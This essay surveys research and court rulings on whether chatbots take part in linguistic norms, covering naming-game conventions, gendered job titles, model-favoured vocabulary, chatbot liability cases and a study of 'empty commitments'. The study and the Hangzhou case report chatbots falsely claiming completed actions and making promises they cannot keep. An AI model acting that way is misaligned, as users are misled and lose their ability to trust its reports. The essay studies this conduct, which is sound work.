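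0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095.

Before the meeting it was exactly one. After a failure, the model switches away from Q slightly more readily than from M, and this difference adds up over many meetings. Across all the histories an agent is likely to have by its third interaction, the probability of choosing M is already 56.3%. Testing a single agent at the start of the game would not have revealed this bias.

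### Overturning a convention

Once a population had settled on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% is enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. In a single run in the 2026 replication, six committed agents among 24 overturned a convention after 162 interactions.

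The committed agents win by repeating their letter, without arguing for it. The others' only reason to change is that they keep failing to match. This resembles the seed company whose advertising changes what gardeners call a weed. People's usage often changes this way too, so the result does not distinguish models from people, but it is no evidence that a population revises a norm on good grounds.

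### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been repeating what they had learned from published research. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked each whether it recognised the setup. Most identified it as a coordination game and said the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that play would converge.

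In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that an agent can know the game without knowing which letter will win. The models they questioned also assumed the game had only two players. If every agent had permanently kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed. A committed minority also should not be able to overturn the established choice if the other agents simply know they should stay with it.

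The reply is persuasive about the bias and the tipping points. Convergence is less surprising, because the prompt rewards matching and the models can respond to that reward. But where this ability comes from matters little to the question of participation. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games, and nobody concludes from this that the students' conventions are not real.

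### Larger populations

Population size raises a more serious difficulty. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), members of the same team simulated large populations. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after each possible history, then had simple agents choose with those probabilities. According to Anagnou and Salge's summary, the collective preference grows stronger as the population grows, and above a certain size every run that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

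Anagnou and Salge count a regularity as a norm only if the members' influence on one another maintains it and similar groups could have settled on something else. They think the original naming game passes this test, though somewhat weakly because of the collective bias, but above the critical size the result fails it. Lewis's definition is less strict because it only requires the alternative to be workable, and in some of these cases the other word would have been stable, although the population never reaches it.

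### Does any agent treat a departure as a mistake?

Anagnou and Salge define norms by behaviour because, they argue, a definition based on human psychology would miss norms that machines sustain in some other way. This is a good reason to use their definition when studying populations of models. But a population can meet the definition without any agent regarding a use as wrong, so meeting it does not show whether the agents participate in the norm.

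The naming game makes it hard for agents to hold one another to a convention. When an agent that uses the established letter meets one that doesn't, both lose 50 points, and nothing indicates which of them has departed from the convention. Neither knows that there is a population, so neither can tell the other what everyone else says. The prompt asks each agent to give a reason for its choice, but its partner sees only the letter. Agents also have no false claims to answer for, because the letters do not name anything. In a tangram game, by contrast, a speaker can apply "the ice skater" to the wrong figure.

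In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents in groups of four repeatedly decided how much of a ten-token allowance to put into a common fund. After each round, every agent privately reported what members typically contributed and what they ought to contribute. The agents agreed more closely about typical contributions than about what members ought to contribute. On average, agents that had given less than they thought right made up about a fifth of the gap in the next round, though GPT-4o-mini hardly adjusted.

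These agents distinguish what people do from what they ought to do, at least in their reports. However, the prompts told the agents to consider what the group seemed to expect and reminded them of their own earlier answers. Just adding the questions raised contributions in all four models, so some of the agents' sense of what people ought to do came from the experimenters.

In versions where the agents could talk before deciding, some argued for a change. In the first seven rounds, 23.1% of messages proposed a different amount from the one first suggested in that round's discussion. In the last six rounds, only 4.6% did, and 98.3% of messages expressed agreement. The agents may simply have settled the matter, as people do. But 88.6% of messages expressed agreement from the start, and the models were small, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well current models would defend a minority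 view.

A small change to the naming game would allow a better test. After a mismatch, each agent could send its partner one sentence. In one version, a committed minority would use these sentences to give a good reason for adopting a new name, for instance that the established name is easily confused with another the group needs. In the other version, the minority would only insist on the new name. If a smaller minority could win when it gave a good reason, the population would be responding to the reason as well as to how often agents heard the name.

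## Changes in usage made by communities and spread by models

People who want to change a word often give reasons, and their opponents answer them. The Swedish gender-neutral pronoun "hen" dates from a 1966 proposal. Some media outlets banned it in 2012, and it has since entered the dictionary. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) recounts this history. It also describes an objection from the Spanish language academy, which holds that using a masculine noun for a mixed group loses no information about the people in it.

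Usage can also change without anyone arguing for the change. For example, words that chatbots use unusually often have become more common in scientific writing, and apparently in speech. Changing how millions of people talk might seem enough to make a system a participant in their language.

### Gender-neutral terms

Two movements have tried to change English job titles such as "fireman" and "congressman". *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions* (Watson, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that feminist reformers recommended neutral terms such as "firefighter" for everyone, to weaken the association between jobs and gender. Later reformers, who wanted to include transgender and nonbinary people, recommended neutral terms when someone's gender is unknown but gendered ones for people who choose them. The movements therefore give different but defensible advice about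 a woman who calls herself a congresswoman.

Some of the same researchers had already tested how models respond to these reforms. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, gave nine models, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, sentences such as "Hayden left ___ computer on". They compared the probabilities of the words that could fill the gap:

neutral share = P(neutral) / [P(neutral) + P(feminine) + P(masculine)].

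If a model gives "congressperson" a probability of 2%, "congresswoman" 3% and "congressman" 5%, the neutral share is 20%. The researchers then put different instructions in front of the sentence. In some, they asked for "correct" or "natural" language. In others, they asked the model to sound progressive or conservative, or named a value, such as avoiding misgendering or keeping to traditional values.

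For pronouns, asking the model for correct or natural language generally had an effect closer to asking it to sound conservative than to asking it to sound progressive. For job titles, the comparison with political labels gave mixed results. With the prompts about values, correct or natural language was closer to the conservative side in almost all cases.

Watson and colleagues call this a political bias, a somewhat stronger claim than their method supports. Prompts about inclusive language raised the neutral share more than the word "progressive" did, and this alone makes "correct" look more conservative. A model would also produce the pronoun result if it had only learned that few people use "they" for a named person. Still, a user who asks for correct English and gets "he" has been given one side's answer without being told that the usage is disputed.

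The same experiments found that models mostly use neutral terms less readily in plain sentences than when the prompt draws attention to the choice of word. For text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, the fitted regression implies a share for "they" of about 5% in a plain sentence about Hayden (on the logistic scale usual for such regressions). Adding the sentence "You are choosing what pronoun to use" raises the share to about 32%, and adding that Hayden uses they/them pronouns raises it to about 90%. The increase to 90% is desirable because the prompt gives a relevant fact, but the increase to 32% is odder because the extra sentence contains no information about Hayden. However, people also use reform terms more when they are thinking about their words than when they are speaking out of habit, so the gap does not distinguish models from people.

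### The reasons models give for a revision

In the 2025 study, GPT-4o and three smaller chat models each received 14,229 requests to improve a sentence from someone's personal web page and explain the changes. The models replaced gendered titles more often than neutral ones, usually with something neutral. They treated neutral titles as practically required for nonbinary people and as optional for women and men, which is closer to the later reform than to the feminist one.

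The table covers cases where a model replaced the original title with a different neutral wording, such as "outdoor enthusiast" for either "outdoorsman" or "outdoorsperson". It shows how often the explanation used words connected with each theme.

| Theme of the explanation | Replacing a gendered title | Replacing a neutral title |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 29% | 6% |
| Modern | 11% | 5% |
| Professional | 10% | 12% |
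| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Natural | 4% | 8% |

Watson and colleagues see this as inconsistent, because the models use reformers' arguments against one title and their opponents' arguments against the other. But an editor could sensibly think that "outdoorsman" excludes women and "outdoorsperson" is clumsy, and prefer "outdoor enthusiast" to both.

The models' choices and reasons also changed with details that should hardly matter, which is a better sign of instability. In one example, a model kept "fireman" when the prompt only used the friend's pronouns, but switched to "firefighter" when the prompt stated them explicitly. When models replaced a gendered title with its neutral counterpart, they mentioned inclusiveness in 58% of explanations if the prompt had stated the person's pronouns and in 43% if it had only used them.

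These chat models give reasons for their word choices, which the captioning systems of 2022 could not do. But nobody in the experiment challenged those reasons, so the results do not show whether a model would defend "firefighter" against an objection or apply the same argument to other job titles.

Models also handle established forms better than new ones. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that most models did best with "he" and "she", less well with "they", and worst with recently coined pronouns such as "xe", which the models tended to replace with "he" or "she". Larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 made fewer mistakes. Some systems now seem to use singular "they" readily. When a GPT model in *ProText* (2026) rewrote a post by someone whose gender was not stated, it told a story about "an individual" who had "found themselves at a crossroads". Systems that learn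 from recorded usage will probably follow a reform once enough people have adopted it, but be of little help to the people who first propose it.

### Algospeak and having something at stake

People also change words on purpose to get around the automated filters that social media platforms use to remove or hide posts on subjects such as death, sex and mental health. They write "unalive" for "dead" or "leg booty" for "LGBT+", a practice known as algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) points out that this differs from a secret language because the writers want a broad audience to understand them.

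Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that language models don't invent words like "unalive" to express something that is being suppressed, and probably never will in their current form. People who write "unalive" change their words to avoid losing a conversation that matters to them, and their community shares enough experience to work out what the new word means. A model has nothing at stake in a conversation and no such experience to draw on. Birhane and McGann accept that a prompt could lead a model to swap words or adopt a new one, but they doubt that a model would ever invent one spontaneously in response to suppression.

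No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction directly, but the reference games provide indirect evidence against it. A speaker model changed its wording after researchers rewarded it for short messages that worked, although it had nothing to lose in any ordinary sense. A reward for messages that pass a filter and still reach the reader would presumably favour disguised words in the same way. According to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, malicious bots already adapt their language to evade moderation, though the people who run them have something at stake.

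A direct test could have two models work on a task together through a channel that silently drops any message containing a certain harmless word, such as "ladder". If the sender noticed that some messages went unanswered and coined a substitute that the receiver understood, the prediction would be wrong, at least for models that have a task to complete.

Birhane and McGann could reply that completing a task is not a stake, because nothing bad happens to the model if it fails. That reply has some force, but it concerns whether models can be answerable for words rather than whether they invent them, and more examples of coined words would not settle that question. Stakes also explain less about human usage than the argument suggests. Someone who writes "unalive" only because everyone else on the platform does may have nothing to lose either. Birhane and McGann cite an estimate of around 10,000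 new English words a day, most of them short-lived. If that is roughly right, coining a word is easy, and a new word's effect on the language depends on how many people pick it up.

### Model-favoured words in scientific abstracts

Scientists have certainly published a great many words that models favour. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They adapted a method that epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, *q*, and compared this with the actual share, *p*:

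δ = *p* − *q* and *r* = *p*/*q*.

The ratio *r* is more informative for rare words, and the difference δ is more informative for common ones. The rare word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, while the share of abstracts containing the common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

Earlier abrupt shifts in vocabulary had obvious causes. In 2021 the researchers counted 190 words with unusually large increases, nearly all of them related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 they counted 454, of which 379 were words of style, such as "crucial" and "intricate". No event in medicine would explain the increase in style words.

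Kobak and colleagues grouped words to estimate how many abstracts a model had helped to write. The share of abstracts with at least one of ten common style words was 13.4 percentage points higher than predicted. For a separate group of 291 rarer words, the difference was 13.6 points. They conclude that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The estimate was about 5% for Britain and Australia, about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for papers on computation from China. The low figures for Britain and Australia do not necessarily mean that authors there use models less, because native speakers of English may be better at removing the telltale words.

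The 13.5% is a minimum only if the extra words came directly from models. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a "crucial" written by a model from one written by a scientist who picked up the word from reading model-written text. They think this indirect effect is much smaller and slower.

### Model-favoured words in speech

People's own word choices are easier to distinguish from a chatbot's in unscripted speech, because speakers can't paste in generated text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with episodes from 2023 to 2025, using about 11 million words from each period. Of 20 words associated with language models, 14 became more common and six became less common. Use of the 20 words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while the 3% rise for synonyms that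 models do not favour was not statistically significant. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "realm", which chatbots also supposedly overuse, fell by 18%. The rise in "align" was significant, but people on technology podcasts may have needed the word to talk about AI.

Anderson and colleagues do not claim that chatbots caused the change. Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so models may have amplified a trend that people had started. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the models.

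Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. In an enlarged 2026 version of the study, they transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a weighted mix of words that it does not favour, chosen so that use of the mix followed the same trend as use of the word before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below that of its comparison mix.

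| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The estimate of 44% has a 95% interval from 22% to 63%, and the other early increases are less certain. Other words rose besides "delve", and 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their comparison words. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier, fictitious release dates, they found practically no effect. This is good evidence that the words were not already coming into fashion, but it is not proof, because ChatGPT may also have influenced the comparison words.

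An experiment with 496 people showed how a chatbot could have this effect. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment took place in one session, so it does not show how long the habit lasts.

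People pick up words from each other, and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that users adapted their wording to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to other people. ChatGPT adapted more, scoring 0.442 on a measure of repeating the other side's nouns, compared with 0.141 for its users. But a model normally keeps what it picks up from a user only for that conversation, while the user may go on using the model's words elsewhere, and a single model talks to millions of users.

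The later fall of "delve" is harder to interpret because newspapers and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of machine-written text, and OpenAI's later models also used it less. If models had merely stopped supplying the word, its use should have returned to the comparison level. It fell well below that level, which suggests that some speakers now avoid it. "Delve" also became rarer in PubMed abstracts, falling from about 22 to about 15 occurrences per million words by early 2025, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that it may now carry a stigma. If so, people have started to treat "delve" as a word one ought not to use, despite the models' tendency to use it.

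### When a regularity becomes a norm

Wording that a model uses often needs more than frequency to become a norm. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) proposes a process by which this could happen, called recursive semantic normalization. In this account, models learn from human text and generate new wording. People adopt some of it, and other people, and perhaps later models, learn from language that includes it.

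The account separates four steps: generation, selection, uptake and persistence. In a school, for example, a model generates several phrases for feedback on an essay, and a teacher selects one that seems acceptable by the standards teachers already have. Uptake occurs when the teacher uses the phrase, and persistence when it stays in circulation, perhaps because colleagues copy it into a shared template. A phrase that teachers always delete has no effect on usage, however often it is generated. Companies that train models influence which phrases teachers see, and the school decides which ones last.

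To measure the effect, one also needs a baseline, meaning the language the school would have used without any machine-generated phrases. The machine's contribution is the difference between that and what people actually write. A small contribution can accumulate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of a school's feedback contains a certain phrase, that each year models supply 5% of the feedback in circulation, and that 80% of this machine-supplied feedback contains the phrase. If nothing else changes, the phrase's share in the following year is

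*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.95*x*ₜ + 0.05 × 0.8.

The phrase's share rises to 13.5% after one year, which few people would notice, and to about 38% after ten. If models used the phrase in only 10% of their feedback, its share would never change, and a study of word frequencies would detect nothing even as models wrote more and more of the feedback.

Liapis and Panagopoulos name three signs that such a phrase has become a norm, drawing partly on Brandom:

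- Correction: teachers or editors treat departures from the phrase as errors.
- Expectation: people expect others to use it and believe that others expect the same of them, so leaving it out calls for an explanation.
- Codification: the phrase enters a style guide, template or marking scheme.

In their example, the phrase enters the criteria for marking essays, and students who write differently lose marks. These signs fit the distinction between a norm and a regularity well. Codification is the weakest of them, because a school can leave a phrase in a template that nobody enforces.

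The evidence so far covers only the early steps. Liapis and Panagopoulos consider the evidence for changes in the frequency of single words substantial, but they find none yet for changes in concepts and no systematic evidence for any of the three signs. The little evidence of correction involving "delve", a word that models favoured, suggests correction away from using it.

### Influence without participation

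Even if all three signs appeared, the people in the school would be the ones correcting essays, expecting the phrase and writing it into the marking scheme. Liapis and Panagopoulos state that their account gives no normative authority to what a model produces. The model would have caused a norm to change, much as a spelling checker that underlined "judgement" in every document would spread the spelling "judgment" without having a view on which is correct. A system's influence on usage, however large, is therefore not evidence that it participates in linguistic norms.

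One could object that this standard would exclude most people too, since they also spread words without defending them. The linguist Rudi Keller described language change as an invisible-hand process, in which many people who only want to communicate bring about a result that none of them intended. A podcast host who picks up "delve" from a guest does not argue for it, and most changes in English probably happened this way.

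The objection is right about the change itself. The host's use of "delve" is no more evidence of participation in linguistic norms than the model's is, and influencing usage without arguing for it is not a defect peculiar to machines. The evidence that the host participates comes from other behavior. For example, if a listener complains that "delve" is pretentious, the host may defend the word, drop it, or ask what is wrong with it.

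A model can face the same kind of complaint, and gendered job titles are a better test of its response than "delve" because models already give reasons for their choice of titles. Watson and colleagues worry that a model that calls "outdoorsperson" unnatural may discourage people from adopting it. This effect would again be only influence. But if a user answers that "chairperson" once sounded unnatural too, the model's reply would be evidence about participation.

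## Who is bound by what a company's chatbot says

When a chatbot's mistake costs a user money, someone has to bear the loss. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that said the airline did not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and did not get it.

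The dispute led to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

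The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless about it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so had cost them money. The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada, because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (Two slips of $10 in the decision's arithmetic left the damages $20 too low.)

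Rivers calculated the damages from the bereavement fare, so Moffatt paid roughly what the chatbot's answer had led them to expect, although Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had made a binding promise. The decision is a weak test of the airline's argument because Air Canada barely developed it and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. German courts have since heard fuller versions of the argument.

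### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the chatbot Grok replied to a user of the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denies receiving any. The regional court in Hamburg ordered the operator of Grok's account to stop making the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). The published order omits the operator's name, but a heise online news report, *LG Hamburg*, identifies it as xAI. The court held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on its account. It also thought that users would take Grok's statements as factual, since Grok described them as based on facts. The order was brief and preliminary, and the operator had offered no evidence that the claim was true.

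The Higher Regional Court of Hamm examined the question more thoroughly in May 2026. A medical practice's chatbot had falsely told a user that the practice's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the practice would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data.

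The practice had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided the individual answers. The court replied that the practice had chosen to use the chatbot and could control how it answered. After a consumer association complained, the practice had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling was not yet final in June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this case and Moffatt's as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website.

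Later that month, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that accompany search results. Someone had searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, a combination suggested by Google's search box. The overview described the shop as known for dubious practices and connected it with other companies, although none of the linked pages did so. The court held that this was Google's own statement. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court held that people remain liable for a false statement even if others could find out that it is false.

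A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. City News Service reports that when he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding declaration, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. The law firm Gowling WLG says that Chinese courts apply a fault-based standard to such errors, and that this judgment is final because neither side appealed.

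| Chatbot's statement | Who bore the consequence | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers can claim a bereavement fare after the flight | Air Canada had to pay $812.02 | Negligent misrepresentation |
| Campact receives federal money | xAI must stop making the claim, or risk a fine of up to €250,000 each time | Campact's right to protect its reputation |
| The practice's directors are specialists | The practice must stop making the claim, under the same threat, and pay €260 for the warning letter | Misleading commercial practice |
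| The publisher's shop is involved in scams | Google must stop making the claim, under the same threat | The publisher's right to protect its reputation |
| The user will get 100,000 yuan if the answer is wrong | The user, who got nothing | The promise bound neither the AI nor the developer |

The Canadian and Chinese results can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which a customer can expect the airline to get right, whereas the chatbot Liang used was describing a university that its company didn't run. Few people would expect a company to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake about someone else's campus. American law is less settled. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to end a suit over false statements by its AI, but this only allows the case to continue.

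### Instruments and bearers of normative status

Schlangen argued in 2022 that organisations deploying a language system must take responsibility for its "commitments", because the system cannot "suffer the consequences". Users who disagree with its output also need someone to dispute it with. The Canadian and German rulings support this view, since each required the company to pay or to stop.

In the slides, Schlangen writes that language-producing machines can be instruments "with product liability" but not "carriers of normative status". A kitchen scale is an instrument in this sense. If it shows 500 grams for 400 grams of flour, the owner can return it or claim against the manufacturer, but nobody thinks the scale has broken a promise. A carrier of normative status can take on commitments and be entitled to make claims, and other people can hold it to what it said.

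The courts agreed with Schlangen about who should answer for the system, but all four rulings against a company were based on treating the output as the company's own statement or conduct, not on product liability. The difference matters because product liability depends on whether the product is defective. If an airline's chatbot answers 98% of questions correctly, and its staff do worse, the chatbot may well not be defective. But a passenger who got a wrong answer can still complain that the airline gave them false information.

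The Hangzhou court also rejected the product comparison. Li (2026) reports that it classified AI-generated content as a service, not a product with liability of its own. Schlangen's remark that sellers become committed by what their product says therefore describes the Canadian and German rulings better than his comparison with product liability does.

Schlangen had also anticipated the Munich court's distinction between listing other people's pages and making a new statement from them. He wrote that a search engine points to sources that have reputations of their own, whereas a language model used to answer questions removes that link without replacing it.

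He thought that deployers also commit themselves to a claim implicit in every use of language, that this is how people ought to talk. None of these rulings holds deployers to that claim. A user whose editing software changes "firefighter" to "fireman" would have trouble showing any damage.

### Promises with nothing behind them

Air Canada could have honoured its chatbot's answer, but a chatbot can also promise something that no part of the system is able to do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that the system, as its operator has set it up, has no means of keeping. They represent a commitment as

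*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩,

which means that *x* owes *y* the action *α* once condition *φ* holds, within the time *δ*, unless *ρ* releases *x*. If a chatbot promises to remind a user at nine tomorrow, *α* is the reminder and *φ* is the arrival of nine o'clock. The commitment is empty if the system has no way to carry out *α* when *φ* holds and within *δ*.

A chatbot's promise can be empty for three reasons. The chatbot may lack the ability to keep it, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool. It may not be running at the right time, as when it promises a reminder but runs only when the user writes. Or the promise may depend on someone else, as when it says that a colleague will call back but has no way to ask one. Such a promise is empty from the start, so the operator can detect it from a single reply and a description of the system, whereas a broken promise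 comes to light only later.

Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests, of which 93 were for reminders or follow-ups and 50 each were for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering something for next time. They gave each model these requests without tools, with basic tools such as a clock, and with basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact staff. A reply also failed if it falsely reported an action as done ("Reminder set") or promised something the model could do but didn't use the tool needed to do it. The table shows failure rates for a general-purpose assistant.

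| Model | No tools | No tools, but told what it cannot do | With a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% | 25% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 21% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35% | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Without tools, the four smaller models failed in 45.9% of replies on average. In 37.2% they made an empty commitment, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they had not. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was lower, at 4.4%, mostly because it said it could not do what the user asked. It also judged all the models, including itself, so its score is less certain.

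The 45.9% is probably too high as an estimate for ordinary use. The judge tended to count some honest refusals as failures, and correcting for this alone could lower the figure to 31.5%. The researchers also wrote roughly half of the requests from templates, because they found no suitable ones in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Across a general-purpose and a customer-service assistant, the models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of those adapted from commands to voice assistants and 12.0% of those from customer support. Even a 12.0% failure rate would mean many empty promises for a company with thousands of customers.

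In Brandom's terms, these replies have the form of a commitment that the speaker is not entitled to make. The model has learned what people say when they agree to remind someone, but the operator decides whether it can set a reminder. Telling the smaller models what they could not do reduced their failure rate to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite replies flagged by an automatic checker was more effective, reducing failures by 42.5 percentage points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler. However, this only removed the promise of a reminder and could not make the model set one.

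### Is there a gap that operators cannot fill?

Guido Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that operators cannot answer for everything their chatbots say. Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people. If someone promises to mow a neighbour's lawn and doesn't, the neighbour has a complaint that other people don't. A chatbot seems unable to owe anyone anything, so many philosophers regard the operator as the real speaker and the chatbot as its proxy. Löhr accepts this for simple assistants. Someone who orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa has a contract with Amazon, and if socks arrive instead, Amazon has to apologise.

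But Löhr then imagines a later Alexa that spends its first year learning from its owner and whose manual warns of early mistakes. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, Alexa says it will, and the owner comes home to cold food. Amazon would have to answer for a defective device, but this one is not defective, because making mistakes is part of how it learns. Amazon did not control this failure, could not have predicted it and cannot explain it. Löhr concludes that nobody is accountable to the owner for what Alexa said it would do. He argues that people must therefore either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots do not really speak.

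One reply is that courts already fill this gap. The medical practice in Hamm also argued that nobody had controlled the individual answer, and it lost because it controlled the system that produced the answer. The Munich court held Google responsible partly to avoid such a gap. If Google had only had to act on reported, obvious violations, the publisher might have had no remedy against less obvious ones, since it could not sue the linked websites over a statement they had never made.

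Löhr's argument from unpredictability is also weaker than it seems. An operator cannot foresee each reply, but it can use Tang and colleagues' method to estimate in advance how often its chatbot will make promises it cannot keep. The operator is also not excused if the system is still learning. A shop is responsible for what a trainee tells customers, even though everyone expects trainees to make mistakes.

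Löhr could answer that the listener was owed something other than a legal remedy. He holds that discussions of chatbots focus on impersonal legal and moral responsibility and neglect what speakers owe each other. The rulings partly support him. Only Moffatt and Liang sued over what a chatbot had told them, and Liang lost. Campact and the publisher were the subjects of false statements, and a consumer association brought the Hamm case. But Air Canada owed a duty of care to Moffatt as a customer, so an operator can have an obligation to a particular listener.

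None of these rulings depended on a chatbot having learned from its owner, so they do not directly test Löhr's main example. His argument is strongest for mistakes too small to take to court, such as the wrong starting time for a film, where the listener may want only an admission and a correction. Moffatt got an admission a year before the tribunal's decision, when an Air Canada representative acknowledged by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

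## Whether a chatbot asserts anything when it answers a question

The Canadian and German courts held companies responsible for what their chatbots told people, and they could do so without deciding whether the chatbots had asserted anything. Philosophers have examined this question with simpler examples. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* considers a user who asks a chatbot for the capital of France and gets the answer "The capital of France is Paris". The user can use this answer to plan a trip, infer that Paris is in France, and rule out Lyon as the capital. If a friend had given the same answer, nobody would doubt that the friend had asserted something.

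Whether a chatbot asserts anything when it answers a question depends on what taking part in a linguistic practice involves. Taking part may be a capacity, like being able to swim, which a system has once it can do certain things. Or it may be a status that depends on other people, like being a referee, and a spectator doesn't gain that status by calling every offside correctly.

### Passing the buck

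Suppose a pupil writes "Paris" in a quiz because a teacher said so. If someone challenges the answer, the pupil can refer them to the teacher, who has to justify the claim or take it back. In his 2025 talk on "unreal speakers", Schlangen calls this epistemic buck-passing, a term from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. The teacher has made a commitment in Brandom's sense, which for Schlangen requires that the teacher can face consequences for breaking it.

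From this he argues that chatbots do not assert, because assertion requires commitment, commitment requires a person whom others can sanction, and a chatbot is not a person. He calls its output *assertion′*. This can give the user the same belief about Paris as an assertion would, but it does not entitle the user to that belief, because the chatbot faces no consequences if the answer is wrong. A user who repeats the answer and is challenged is left responsible for defending it, often unexpectedly.

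Schlangen describes a person as a single individual who keeps itself alive and can be lost for good. Many copies of a chatbot run at once, and its owner maintains it and can restore it from a backup. However well a model imitates a person's behaviour, he says, it still differs in that a person "has reasons to care for itself" and is therefore open to sanctions. His argument depends mostly on this comparison. Schlangen points out that someone who is sure that chatbots assert could reverse the argument and conclude that they are persons.

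The talk goes beyond Schlangen's 2022 paper. There, participation was mainly a matter of what a speaker does with norms, and whether people should let a capable system take part was a separate question. In 2025 he made participation depend on the answer to that question. He sums this up as "norm participation is grounded in mutually recognised personhood", so a model that argued flawlessly about the word "capital" would still not be taking part. The underlying thought is older. In *Wer spricht da?*, a talk in German, Schlangen (2026) credits the remark about caring for oneself to his own 2021 work.

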